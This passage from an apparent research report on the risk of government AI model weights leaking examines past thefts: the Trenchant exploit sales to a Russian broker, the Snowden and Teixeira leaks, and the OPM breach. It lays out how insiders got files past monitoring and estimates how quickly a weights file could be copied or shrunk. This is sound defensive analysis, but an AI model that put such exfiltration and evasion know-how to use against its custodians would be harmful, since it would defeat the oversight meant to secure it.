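Williams stole from a company whose security looked stricter than DevLAN's. Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits and sells them only to the United States and select allied governments. Many are zero-days, which use flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network. Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant.

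In April 2022, Williams used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys exploits and advertises that its customers include the Russian government. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), an account of the court papers, he copied code from the company's networks in Washington and Sydney onto a portable hard drive, removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, and sent the code to the buyer. He signed a separate contract for each product. The first was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, and one from December 2023 was for $2 million. The contracts also included extra payments if the exploits kept working and if Williams updated them.

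Altogether he sold at least eight exploit components over about three years. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had Williams, who became general manager that month, oversee the investigator. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had gone online from an air-gapped device. In February 2025, the company suspended a developer and later fired him. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied stealing them. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's thefts.

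The FBI ran its own investigation and interviewed Williams on July 2, 2025. He told agents the most plausible way for an insider to take code off the network without setting off its alarms, and later admitted that he had used that method himself. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* recounts that only days before the interview, he had delivered another product to the Russians under a $500,000 contract. Agents confronted him with their evidence in August, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty on October 29 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and on February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. In May, Zero Day reported, the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, though prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

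Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products rather than classified tools, that Williams had chosen the ones he thought least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors could not show he knew they would reach the Russian government. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. The US Treasury found, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, that Operation Zero had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams had seen signs of resale himself when he recognised his own code in use by a South Korean broker, and he then sold the Russians at least one more product.

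Given the defence's point about classification, a count of stolen classified files would leave out Williams's case, even though he admitted that he had harmed the American and Australian intelligence communities. Model weights also start as a company's commercial property, and under the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026, a contractor may well host them. A theft from that contractor could be recorded as a loss of trade secrets even if the stolen copy was kept only for government use.

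### The Coruna iPhone kit

A third set of tools may have come from the same company, but the evidence is much weaker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on March 3, describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that an attacker can combine in five ways to take over a phone. The kit worked on iPhone software versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Google tracked the kit across three users in 2025. In February, it captured parts of the kit from an attack by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same software on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google said it was unclear how the kit had spread, though it suspected a market in second-hand exploits.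 Apple had already fixed the flaws by the time Google saw the kit in use, but phones without the updates were still at risk. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reported that the US government's cybersecurity agency had ordered federal agencies to patch three of the flaws.

The claim that an American company built Coruna comes mostly from anonymous sources. Two former L3Harris employees, who knew the company's iPhone tools but did not have permission to speak, told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed the kit at least in part. L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment, according to *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). TechCrunch's headline called the company the "likely" builder. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security,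 2026) restated this as "definitely of US origin", which is stronger than two anonymous sources can support. The same post quotes Cole, of the phone security company iVerify, who said the code had the hallmarks of modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government.

Technical evidence links Coruna to an earlier campaign but does not establish which country it came from. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compared the kit with the exploits from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky researchers had discovered on their own colleagues' iPhones. One of Coruna's exploits was an updated version of one from that campaign, and the others shared its underlying code. Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had written the exploits of this type in both, but did not name the author. Google noted that the developers wrote their comments in native English, which is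 consistent with an American supplier but also with a British or Australian one.

It is more likely than not that an American supplier built at least part of Coruna, since two people with relevant knowledge said so and the code is compatible with their account. But no public evidence shows that Williams sold it. The dates suggest that he may have, because the kit checks for software and processors from late 2023, when Williams was selling Trenchant's products to a Russian buyer, but prosecutors have never disclosed which devices his eight components attacked. The first user that Google saw was the customer of a surveillance company, so the kit could have leaked from a buyer after a legitimate sale. Coruna therefore shouldn't count as a separate leak by a government or its contractor, since it might be part of the Williams case or might not be a theft from a custodian.

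### Motive, access and detection lag

Schulte and Williams had different motives. Prosecutors said that Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA for how it had responded to his security breaches. He had quarrelled with a colleague and abused his privileges weeks before the theft, so the agency had warning signs but did not fully act on them. Williams wanted money, though Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million during the years he was stealing. He and his family described depression, exhaustion and financial pressure, while prosecutors pointed to $718,000 spent on holidays. His employer considered him a successful manager and promoted him. Screening for angry employees might have stopped Schulte, but it would probably have missed Williams.

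Model weights may be more tempting than hacking tools to someone like Williams. The Russian broker advertised up to $20 million for some phone exploits in 2023, and a working copy of a current leading model would probably be worth far more to a rival government.

Both men had unusually powerful access. Schulte had been an administrator and gave himself administrator rights again after losing them. Williams had "super user" rights, which let him see all the data, activity and logs on Trenchant's secure network. The few administrators able to copy a government model's weights would have similar powers, and such people are the hardest to monitor. Schulte deleted the record of what he had done, and Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. Someone outside an administrator's control needs to check that administrator's work, and neither organisation ensured this.

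The air gap at Trenchant prevented hackers from reaching the code over the internet, as one would at Los Alamos, but it did not stop Williams, who worked inside the building and could connect a drive.

Trenchant's detection lag is harder to measure than the CIA's. The FBI's warning came in October 2024, thirty months after Williams's first sale, but the public court papers do not identify which product had turned up with the foreign broker. Prosecutors numbered the products from one to eight. If the numbers follow the order of sale, Williams sold only the first before December 2023. In that case, the lag was about thirty months if the broker had that product and at most ten months if it had a later one. Investigators took another ten months after the warning to get a confession, and Williams sold at least one more product in that time.

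The CIA discovered its loss only because WikiLeaks published the tools, and Trenchant discovered its loss only because a foreign broker offered its code for sale. A foreign intelligence service that stole model weights would have good reason not to publish or sell them, so the theft would probably take longer to discover than these two, which took from under a year to two and a half years.

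## The Snowden and Teixeira document leaks

The Snowden and Teixeira leaks involved documents rather than hacking tools, and both men worked in computer support. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave a large archive to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared documents with an online group until his arrest in April 2023. The people who maintain a government AI system will have similar jobs, so the two cases help show what such staff can access and how closely they are monitored.

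### Snowden's downloads in Hawaii

The most detailed official account of Snowden's 2013 leak is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Committee staff spent two years on it but did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. They relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. The committee was openly hostile to Snowden, and some of what it wrote about his earlier life appears to be wrong. Its account of how he downloaded the documents is more reliable, because much of it comes from the NSA's forensic work.

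At the end of March 2012, Snowden moved to an NSA site in Hawaii, where he worked as a systems administrator for Dell. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. In June he installed a software patch that crashed some servers, quarrelled with a manager about it by email, and received a reprimand. On July 12, he started downloading files in bulk. He used wget and DownThemAll, two automatic download programs that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators to use. Where internal web pages had numbered addresses, he wrote short scripts to collect them in order.

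He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. He also persuaded several co-workers to give him their login details so he could open files he could not reach from his own account. One of the co-workers later lost a security clearance and resigned.

Snowden gathered the files on his own network drive, but he still had to get them out of the building, and the NSA logged activity on its ordinary desktop computers. In late August 2012, he asked for a "thin-on-thick" workstation, a full desktop computer used only to display a virtual desktop running on a server. Many desks in Hawaii had one during a change of equipment, so he needed no special approval. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he exploited a loophole in this setup. The government blacked out the exact steps in the published report, but a footnote indicates that he moved the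 files to removable media.

In late March 2013, Snowden took a job as an analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk did not have the same kind of workstation as his old one, so to copy files out he went back after hours to the old desk, a twenty-minute drive away in a building where he no longer had any work.

There were several chances to stop Snowden. In 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive held far more data than most and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. His downloads didn't trigger the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic because his job involved moving data in bulk. The CIA, which employed him until 2009, had put a warning in a shared clearance database, but the NSA had checked the database about three weeks before the warning appeared. In 2010,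 the CIA refused to let him work on its systems as a contractor. The company that reviewed his background in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors.

On May 15, 2013, Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of medical leave. He flew to Hong Kong four days later. His employer, Booz Allen, started looking for him only when he failed to return, and by then reporters had the files. It reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first story. That was 328 days after Snowden's first bulk download, almost the same as the 321 days between Schulte's theft from the CIA and the first WikiLeaks release.

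The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden removed, or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of programs like wget, disabled removable media for staff who did not need it, and required two people for any transfer to such media. The NSA adopted a list of improvements after the leak, but four were still unfinished in August 2016.

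### How many documents Snowden took

In its report on Snowden, the House Intelligence Committee put the number of documents he removed at "more than 1.5 million" in one part and "nearly 1.5 million" in another. The committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), called the number an estimate. The documents came from the NSA's internal network and a top-secret network that the intelligence agencies share.

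Intelligence chiefs had been less certain. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time of the leak, told an interviewer that "we don't have an accurate way of counting" what Snowden took. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Lie About Edward Snowden That Just Won't Die* quotes the interview, in which Alexander said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. In June 2014, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said Snowden had taken less than officials first thought. Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take?* reported his explanation that Snowden had looked at many files he wasn't able to remove. Kelley's *The US Now Thinks Snowden Took 1.5 Million Documents* reported the official estimate at the time, which was that Snowden had given journalists 200,000 documents and "probably downloaded" up to 1.5 million more.

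Two of the journalists who received the archive, Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill, gave a much lower figure, about 60,000, according to Techdirt's *James Clapper Admits What Everyone's Been Saying For Months* (2014).

| Number of documents | What the number refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | Published or cited in the press by August 2016 | House Intelligence Committee |
| About 60,000 | Taken, according to two journalists who had the archive | Techdirt |
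| 200,000 | Given to journalists, according to officials in 2014 | Kelley |
| About 1.5 million | Removed, according to the committee in 2016 | House Intelligence Committee |

The 1.5 million figure also leaves out some 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. emptywheel's *One Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) pointed this out and argued that Congress had reasons to want the largest possible number, such as getting the Defense Department more money to deal with the leak. The blank files suggest that much of the time, Snowden's software collected whatever it found.

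The journalists knew which documents they had received, but not whether Snowden had kept or destroyed others. The gap between the estimates probably exists because officials counted everything he had opened or copied inside the network, and he took only part of it out of the building. The lower figures are therefore better evidence of what reached outsiders, and 1.5 million is closer to an upper limit. The Defense Department still reviewed all 1.5 million documents because it could not rule out that a foreign government had them.

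An organization holding model weights could face the same uncertainty about a single file. Administrators may read the weights every time they back them up or move them between machines, and the logs might record that access but not whether a copy then went anywhere else.

### Teixeira's posts on Discord

Teixeira joined the Air National Guard in 2019 and served with the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. His main duty was to maintain and fix other wing members' classified workstations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He received a top-secret clearance for this job in 2021. The clearance also covered "sensitive compartmented information", the category for material from especially delicate intelligence sources.

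Prosecutors say Teixeira started sharing classified information in about January 2022 on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He used a secure workstation on the base to make hundreds of searches for intelligence unrelated to his work. At first he typed what he had read into the chat. Later he carried documents out of the building, photographed them at his family's home, and posted the images.

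Accounts differ on why Teixeira switched from transcribing documents to photographing them. The FBI's affidavit suggests that he feared being caught transcribing text at work. Members of the group told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that he was annoyed that others weren't taking him seriously. Both may be true, since photographs showing classification markings are more convincing than typed text and quicker to make.

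Teixeira posted images of hundreds of documents, many of them top secret, on subjects that included Russian and Ukrainian troop movements. The full number is unknown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) reports that agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and game console in a dumpster at his house. By then, the chat server he ran had disappeared, and he had told another user to delete all messages. Prosecutors added that some of the material he had viewed had not surfaced publicly.

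Teixeira's superiors had seen some of this behaviour and warned him twice, telling him not to take notes on classified intelligence and to stop his "deep dives" into it. He kept his access and carried on. The Air Force inspector general later found that supervisors who knew of warning signs had not reported them in full to security officials. In December 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that the Guard also removed the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and took the unit's intelligence group off its mission.

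Prosecutors used audit records from government computers to show that from about February 2022 Teixeira had opened hundreds of documents unrelated to his job. The leak lasted more than a year, but it might have lasted only weeks if anyone had been checking those records against his duties.

The Guard did not discover the leak through its own monitoring. The group had roughly two dozen members, and prosecutors thought some were probably foreign citizens. A member reposted the documents elsewhere, and they spread until the press noticed them in April 2023. On April 9, Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat published an account of how the documents had moved between servers, as emptywheel's *The Investigation into Jack Teixeira* (2023) notes. The next day, the FBI interviewed a user who gave a basic description of the poster. According to PBS's *Billing records from Discord server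 helped FBI identify suspect*, Discord's billing records then helped lead agents to Teixeira, whom prosecutors charged on April 13. In November 2024, a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

In March 2023, Teixeira told the group he was going to stop posting. If its members had kept the documents to themselves, the Air Force might never have learned of the leak.

### Why support staff could see so much

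Under US rules, reading a secret document requires both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that the reader needs the document for their work. In both leaks, the computer systems kept out people without a clearance reasonably well, but the government relied mostly on trust to keep cleared staff from reading documents they didn't need.

Snowden and Teixeira got their access in different ways. Snowden had administrator rights, which let him search other people's drives and move files in bulk. Administrators need access to files to repair, move or back them up. Teixeira fixed workstations and seems to have needed no special technical powers for the leak. He had to have a high clearance because he worked in rooms full of classified computers, and his account then let him search intelligence reports much as an analyst would, although he did not need to read them to repair the computers.

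A government AI system will have support staff of both kinds to replace failed drives, install new versions of a model, run backups and manage accounts. None of them needs a personal copy of the weights, but several may be able to make one. So may anyone who can borrow an administrator's login, much as Snowden used his co-workers' credentials.

Weights are easier to protect than documents in one respect, because software loads the weights file and users never need to open it. An intelligence report is useless unless people read it, so an agency has to give many employees access, and it is hard to work out who needs which report. A custodian of weights could deny all staff routine read access and require two people to approve any copy, without slowing down ordinary users. The committee said similar controls would have stopped Snowden, though the NSA was slow to extend such controls to its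 own administrators even after the leak.

### Motives for a leak

Snowden has said that he acted because the public had a right to know about mass surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee disputed that motive. It found no record of his raising legal or moral objections with any oversight official. It also pointed out that Snowden had called Clapper's misleading testimony to Congress in March 2013 his breaking point, but had begun the downloads eight months earlier, only weeks after his reprimand. One co-worker remembered Snowden saying, years before the leak, that the government had overreached on surveillance, while another recalled that he had no doubts about the legality of the NSA's work.

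Snowden said the full report was "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). Barton Gellman, another of the journalists who received the files, had already responded to the committee's short public summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. Gellman had seen state records showing that Snowden earned a high school equivalency diploma, which the committee said he never obtained. He had also seen Army records of Snowden's leg fractures, which the committee had dismissed as shin splints. These errors make the committee a poor judge of Snowden's character, but they have little bearing on how he removed the files.

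Gellman argued that the disclosures did some harm but far more good. He and a colleague revealed that the NSA was intercepting traffic between the data centres of large internet companies. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others then encrypted those links, so the agency had to rely more on legal demands to the companies. A federal appeals court also ruled, in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised, and Congress ended the programme that year.

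The committee's main reply was that the vast majority of the documents concerned military and intelligence work, not Americans' privacy. This is compatible with Gellman's argument. Snowden copied indiscriminately, and reporters later did most of the selecting. The small selection they published could serve the public even if the full archive would have been very damaging in the wrong hands.

Weights are poorly suited to this kind of disclosure. A secret court order shows a reader what the government has done, but weights are just numbers until someone runs the model, and running it shows what the model can do, not how an agency has used it. An employee who objected to the government's use of a model would find better evidence in the contracts, the instructions given to the model or the logs of its answers. A reporter could also remove the most dangerous parts of those documents before publishing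 them, but could not publish an extract of the weights that was both useful and harmless.

Some people might still release weights on principle. An employee could believe that no government or small group of companies should have sole control of a very capable model, or might want outsiders to test a version that an agency had altered. But the employee would have to accept that every hostile government and criminal group would permanently get the model too, which many people who work with frontier models worry about. This motive is therefore probably much rarer than the motive to leak documents.

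Attorney General Merrick Garland said that Teixeira was trying to impress anonymous friends on the internet. His lawyers said that he only wanted to educate his friends about world events, according to Good Morning America's *Lawyers for Jack Teixeira argue for reduced sentence*. Neither account involves money or a political cause, and he took requests from other users, which fits a wish for attention. The same motive could easily lead someone to leak model weights, since a secret government model would impress an online group at least as much as a battlefield map. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum, with no apparent profit motive, while Meta was sharing them only with approved researchers.

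### Copying pages and copying a file

Teixeira typed out or photographed documents page by page, a method that would not work on weights. Each page was useful by itself, and a few hundred were enough to cause an international scandal. A fraction of a weights file is almost useless, because the model uses all of its layers to produce every answer. A thief could repair small gaps with further training, but would still need nearly the whole file.

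A file of model weights is far too large to copy by hand. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which is about 130 million pages of text by the conversion the CIA used when it estimated Schulte's theft. Anyone with a clearance and a phone at home could have done what Teixeira did, but stealing weights requires an account that can read the file and a way to move terabytes out of the system.

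Snowden had both. If his 1.5 million documents averaged one megabyte each, which is a guess, they would have totaled 1.5 terabytes, close to the size of the model in this example. A pocket-sized drive can hold that much, and copying two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes less than three hours. An administrator could also remove the file in pieces over several weeks, as long as the custodian did not replace the model in the meantime. Another option would be to shrink the file first by storing each weight less precisely, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

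A thief needs a nearly complete copy of the weights, which gives the custodian some protection. If the NSA had caught Snowden halfway through, it would still have lost many secrets, but a custodian who interrupts a theft of weights halfway has probably prevented the leak. This helps only if an alarm goes off within hours and somebody acts on it. A good alarm is feasible because one large file in a known place is easier to watch than millions of documents. However, staff who run AI systems regularly move very large files, and the NSA's alerts missed Snowden because bulk transfers were part of his normal work.

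A count of past leaks that could have been thefts of weights should therefore include Snowden's but not Teixeira's. Including every leak by a cleared employee who printed documents would make the risk to weights look too high. Teixeira's case is better evidence about supervision. The managers who warned him left him with enough access to continue, as did the managers who warned Schulte before he copied the CIA's archives.

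## The breach of the Office of Personnel Management

Insiders took most of the secrets in the cases so far, but outsiders broke into the network of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, and copied whole databases in 2014 and 2015. Security researchers generally attribute the intrusion to hackers working for the Chinese government. The files describe millions of people who applied for security clearances, so the theft may have made it easier to find and recruit insiders at other agencies.

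### What OPM held and lost

OPM helps other agencies to hire and train staff. At the time, it also ran background checks for most agencies on people who applied for jobs and security clearances, though the CIA did its own. According to *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a short guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the files from these checks could show whether an applicant had used illegal drugs, abused alcohol, had money problems or seen a professional about their mental health. Investigators collect such details partly to judge who might be open to blackmail or bribery, so a foreign intelligence service can use the files to find people to blackmail or bribe.

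The intruders stole background-investigation data on 21.5 million people. Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015) reported that 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation and that most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The intruders also took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. About 3.6 million people were in both groups, so the breach affected roughly 22 million people in total. FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016) gives a figure of over 25 million because it counts those people twice. OPM first estimated that the intruders had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, and later raised the estimate to 5.6 million.

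### Two intruders

Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated the breach for a year. The committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012, based on malware found in 2015. A committee staff member said in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) that OPM kept so few records of its network traffic that nobody can tell what the intruders took during roughly the first 17 months.

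On March 20, 2014, US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, told OPM that a third party had noticed data leaving OPM's network. OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder to learn more. During that time, the intruder took manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness told the committee that these documents might have contained the names of important accounts and machines.

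On May 7, while OPM was watching the first intruder, a second one logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that conducted background investigations. The second intruder installed malware and a back door without OPM noticing. The first intruder then put software that records keystrokes on the workstations of several database administrators. Krebs on Security (2016) recounts that this persuaded OPM to act. On May 27, the agency expelled the first intruder in an operation it called the "Big Bang", but the second intruder stayed.

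The second intruder may have been inside even before May. The committee dated the first signs of the activity behind the later thefts to December 2013, and its chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said both intruders had established themselves by the beginning of 2014. The committee did not name a country, but it linked the intruders to two groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, which security companies had tied to China. It thought the two were probably connected because they struck at similar times and, in words quoted by CBS News, "shared the same target."

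By June 23, the second intruder had reached the mainframe that stored the investigation files, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected Congressional Probe Concludes* (2016). FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) cites an official timeline in which copying began on July 3. In October, the intruder moved on to an Interior Department data centre that stored OPM's personnel records.

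| Data removed | When | Amount | Time until OPM found that intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and other technical documents | By spring 2014 | Full extent unknown | Unknown; a third party noticed in March 2014 |
| Background investigation files | July 3 to August 2014 | 21.5 million people | About nine months from the first copying |
| Personnel records | December 15, 2014 | 4.2 million people | Four months |
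| Fingerprints | Around March 26, 2015 | 5.6 million people | Three weeks |

Officials reported how many people these losses affected, but not how much data was taken. If one person's compressed fingerprint scans take up half a megabyte, which is a guess, the stolen fingerprints alone came to almost three terabytes. That is more data than a model with a trillion weights contains, and nobody noticed the theft for three weeks.

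### How OPM found the second intruder

In December 2014, OPM installed a tool that decrypts network traffic so that security staff can inspect it. On April 15, 2015, staff used it to spot odd traffic to opmsecurity.org, a web address registered under the name Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America. Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer at OPM, traced the traffic to a file disguised as McAfee antivirus software, which OPM did not use. On April 23, US-CERT found signs of the December theft in old traffic records.

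OPM discovered the second intruder 286 days after the intruder began copying investigation files, slightly less time than the CIA took to learn of Schulte's theft or the NSA took to learn of Snowden's. The CIA and NSA learned of those thefts through publication, but OPM's own staff found this one before anyone published the files. A custodian can therefore discover a theft that the thief does nothing to reveal, but OPM did so only after installing better tools, and too late to save the data.

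OPM was also slow to describe the losses accurately. When the press reported the first intrusion in July 2014, OPM acknowledged that the intruder had taken material but said it included no personal information. It did not mention that the material concerned the background investigation systems. The committee later accused OPM of misleading the public. A count of government leaks based on agencies' first announcements would have recorded this one as minor.

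### Years of warnings

OPM's inspector general, its independent auditor, had warned about the agency's security since at least fiscal year 2007. In *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015), the official who led the audits told Congress that each of OPM's programme offices had managed its own computer systems. The staff responsible for security often had no background in it and did the work on top of another full-time job. In every annual audit through 2013, the auditors called this a "material weakness", meaning a failing severe enough to prevent an agency from protecting its data adequately.

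By 2014, OPM had begun to give this work to specialists, but other problems had come back. OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) reported that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems lacked a valid authorisation, the formal approval that should follow a security assessment. Two of the 11 hosted more than 65 percent of the systems that OPM ran itself. Two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations, and the auditors warned that weaknesses there "could potentially have national security implications". They advised OPM's director to consider shutting down systems without authorisation, but OPM shut down none of them.

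The auditors did this work between April and September 2014, while the second intruder was copying the investigation files. They published their report on November 12, a month before the personnel records were stolen. The report came too late to protect the investigation files, but OPM had known about some of the underlying weaknesses for years.

A missing authorisation does not by itself let anyone in, and the CIA network that Schulte stole from had passed its certification. Other findings in the audit bore more directly on the theft from OPM. The agency had no complete list of its servers and databases, and its main tool for spotting security incidents received data from only 80 percent of its major systems. Some scans for weaknesses failed because the scanning software lacked the right login details, and some servers were never scanned. Staff could easily have missed an intruder on a machine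 they did not know about or did not monitor.

OPM was slow to fix its system authorisations after the breach. It paused them while it rebuilt its network, and the next year's audit by its Office of the Inspector General reported that up to 23 major systems lacked authorisation.

### Would better controls have stopped the theft?

The committee put much of the blame on weak logins. Federal rules had required two-factor authentication, in this case an identity card as well as a password, since the start of the 2012 fiscal year. The committee reported that 99 percent of OPM's users needed only a password. By contrast, Esser said that over 95 percent of workstations required a card by the end of September 2014. The figures may differ because the card rule applied to computers in the office, while users could still log in from elsewhere with a password. Esser also said that none of OPM's 47 major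 applications required a card, so a card check on the workstation did little to protect the databases from someone already on the network.

Requiring a card for remote logins would "have precluded continued access by the intruder", according to a passage of the report that Krebs quotes. This claim is probably too strong. A card requirement would have made KeyPoint's password useless on its own in May 2014, but would have done less against an intruder who already had a back door. OPM introduced the requirement in early 2015, and the fingerprints were probably stolen after that.

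Elsewhere the committee was more cautious, concluding that basic controls and faster use of advanced security tools could have delayed, limited or possibly prevented the theft. This is easier to accept, because OPM had more than three months between the first warning and the copying of the investigation files, and the tools it later used found the intruder's malware quickly. Stuart McClure, president of the security company Cylance, said that its software found more than 2,000 pieces of malware on OPM's systems. Chaffetz pointed out that some of OPM's old systems could not support encryption, but encryption might not have helped much, because a system normally decrypts data for anyone who logs in with the right credentials.

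OPM spent $7 million on security in the 2015 fiscal year, the least of the 24 agencies listed in the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) noted that only $2 million of this went on preventing malicious activity, compared with $39 million at the Department of Agriculture. Comparing totals is slightly unfair to OPM, which had only about 5,000 employees. But its budget suited a small personnel office and did not reflect the value of its files, which were enough to attract a foreign intelligence service.

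### The replies from Democrats and OPM

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, did not support the Republican report. House Oversight Committee Democrats argued in *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) that it neglected the role of contractors. They pointed out that the intruder had used a contractor's credentials and that hackers had also stolen federal employees' data from contractors, and they called the government's security requirements for such companies inadequate. They also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, whose resignation Chaffetz had repeatedly demanded. They said that the intelligence agencies had not detected the intruders, and that OPM caught them with tools Seymour had introduced.

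The evidence supports the Democrats on who found the breach. CyTech, a security company, said it had discovered the malware during a product demonstration at OPM on April 21, 2015. In a May 2016 letter, Cummings cited interviews and US-CERT reports, collected by the House Oversight Committee (2016), showing that OPM had found the same malware five or six days earlier. However, the argument about contractors does not clear OPM. Federal investigators did not know how the intruder got KeyPoint's credentials, but OPM accepted a password alone.

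OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, replied in *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM* (2016) that the committee's account did not fully reflect the agency's progress. OPM now required multi-factor logins and had put its security staff under a single officer. The Defense Department would build and run the computers for a new National Background Investigations Bureau. Giving that job to the military was close to an admission that a personnel office was a poor place to secure these files.

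### Which custodians of weights resemble OPM

OPM held some of the government's most sensitive files because it provided an administrative service, not because it was good at protecting secrets. The NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories have far more security staff than OPM. Los Alamos also runs its model on an air-gapped network, so an outsider could not steal the weights there the way the intruder stole OPM's files. The breach should therefore have little effect on an estimate of how likely the Los Alamos copy is to leak.

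The OPM breach is much better evidence about a civilian agency that receives a model for testing or everyday work and stores it on an ordinary network. If the agency keeps the model in another department's data centre, as OPM did with its personnel records, the weights also depend on that department's security. It would be dangerous for such an agency to watch an intruder before removing them, as OPM did. OPM lost manuals while it watched, but the agency could lose the entire model in a few hours.

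### Using the files to find insiders

The stolen files could help a foreign service recruit spies, because they identify people who have held clearances and describe their debts, habits and families. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the NSA, called them "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the files would stay useful to China until the people in them "age off".

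These are judgments about what the files make possible. The ODNI case study quotes both men but names no one whom a foreign service recruited with the files. A lack of named cases would prove little, since a successful recruit stays hidden and prosecutors may have good reason not to reveal how a foreign service found someone.

There is somewhat better evidence that the US government feared the stolen records could also be used to expose its spies. Krebs cites a September 2015 Washington Post report that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing after the breach. Because the CIA ran its own background checks, China could have compared the State Department staff at the embassy with the stolen records and suspected anyone who was missing from them. The withdrawal shows that the CIA took this danger seriously, but not that China had made the comparison. An intelligence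 source also told Krebs he wondered whether the intruders had altered files to give clearances to their own recruits, but Krebs reported no evidence that they had.

For model weights, recruiting insiders matters most where the other defences are strong. A foreign service that cannot reach an air-gapped machine over the internet needs someone inside, and a list of cleared people with money problems would shorten the search. But the stolen investigation files stop in the summer of 2014, so they omit engineers who first applied for a clearance later. They also do not show who administers a particular AI system today. The breach has probably raised the risk at better-protected agencies a little, so leaks from different custodians are not entirely independent.

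## Intrusions through suppliers: SolarWinds and the Microsoft email breach

OPM's second intruder got in with a contractor's password. In two later espionage operations, hackers reached federal agencies through the agencies' software suppliers. Russian hackers hid a back door in an update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft key that let them open government mailboxes without a password. An agency that runs a frontier model also depends on suppliers for servers, software and usually the model itself.

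### The tampered update

The first operation centred on Orion, a SolarWinds product that monitors the computers on a network and helps administrators configure them. Orion has to communicate with much of the network to do this, so it is a good place to hide a back door.

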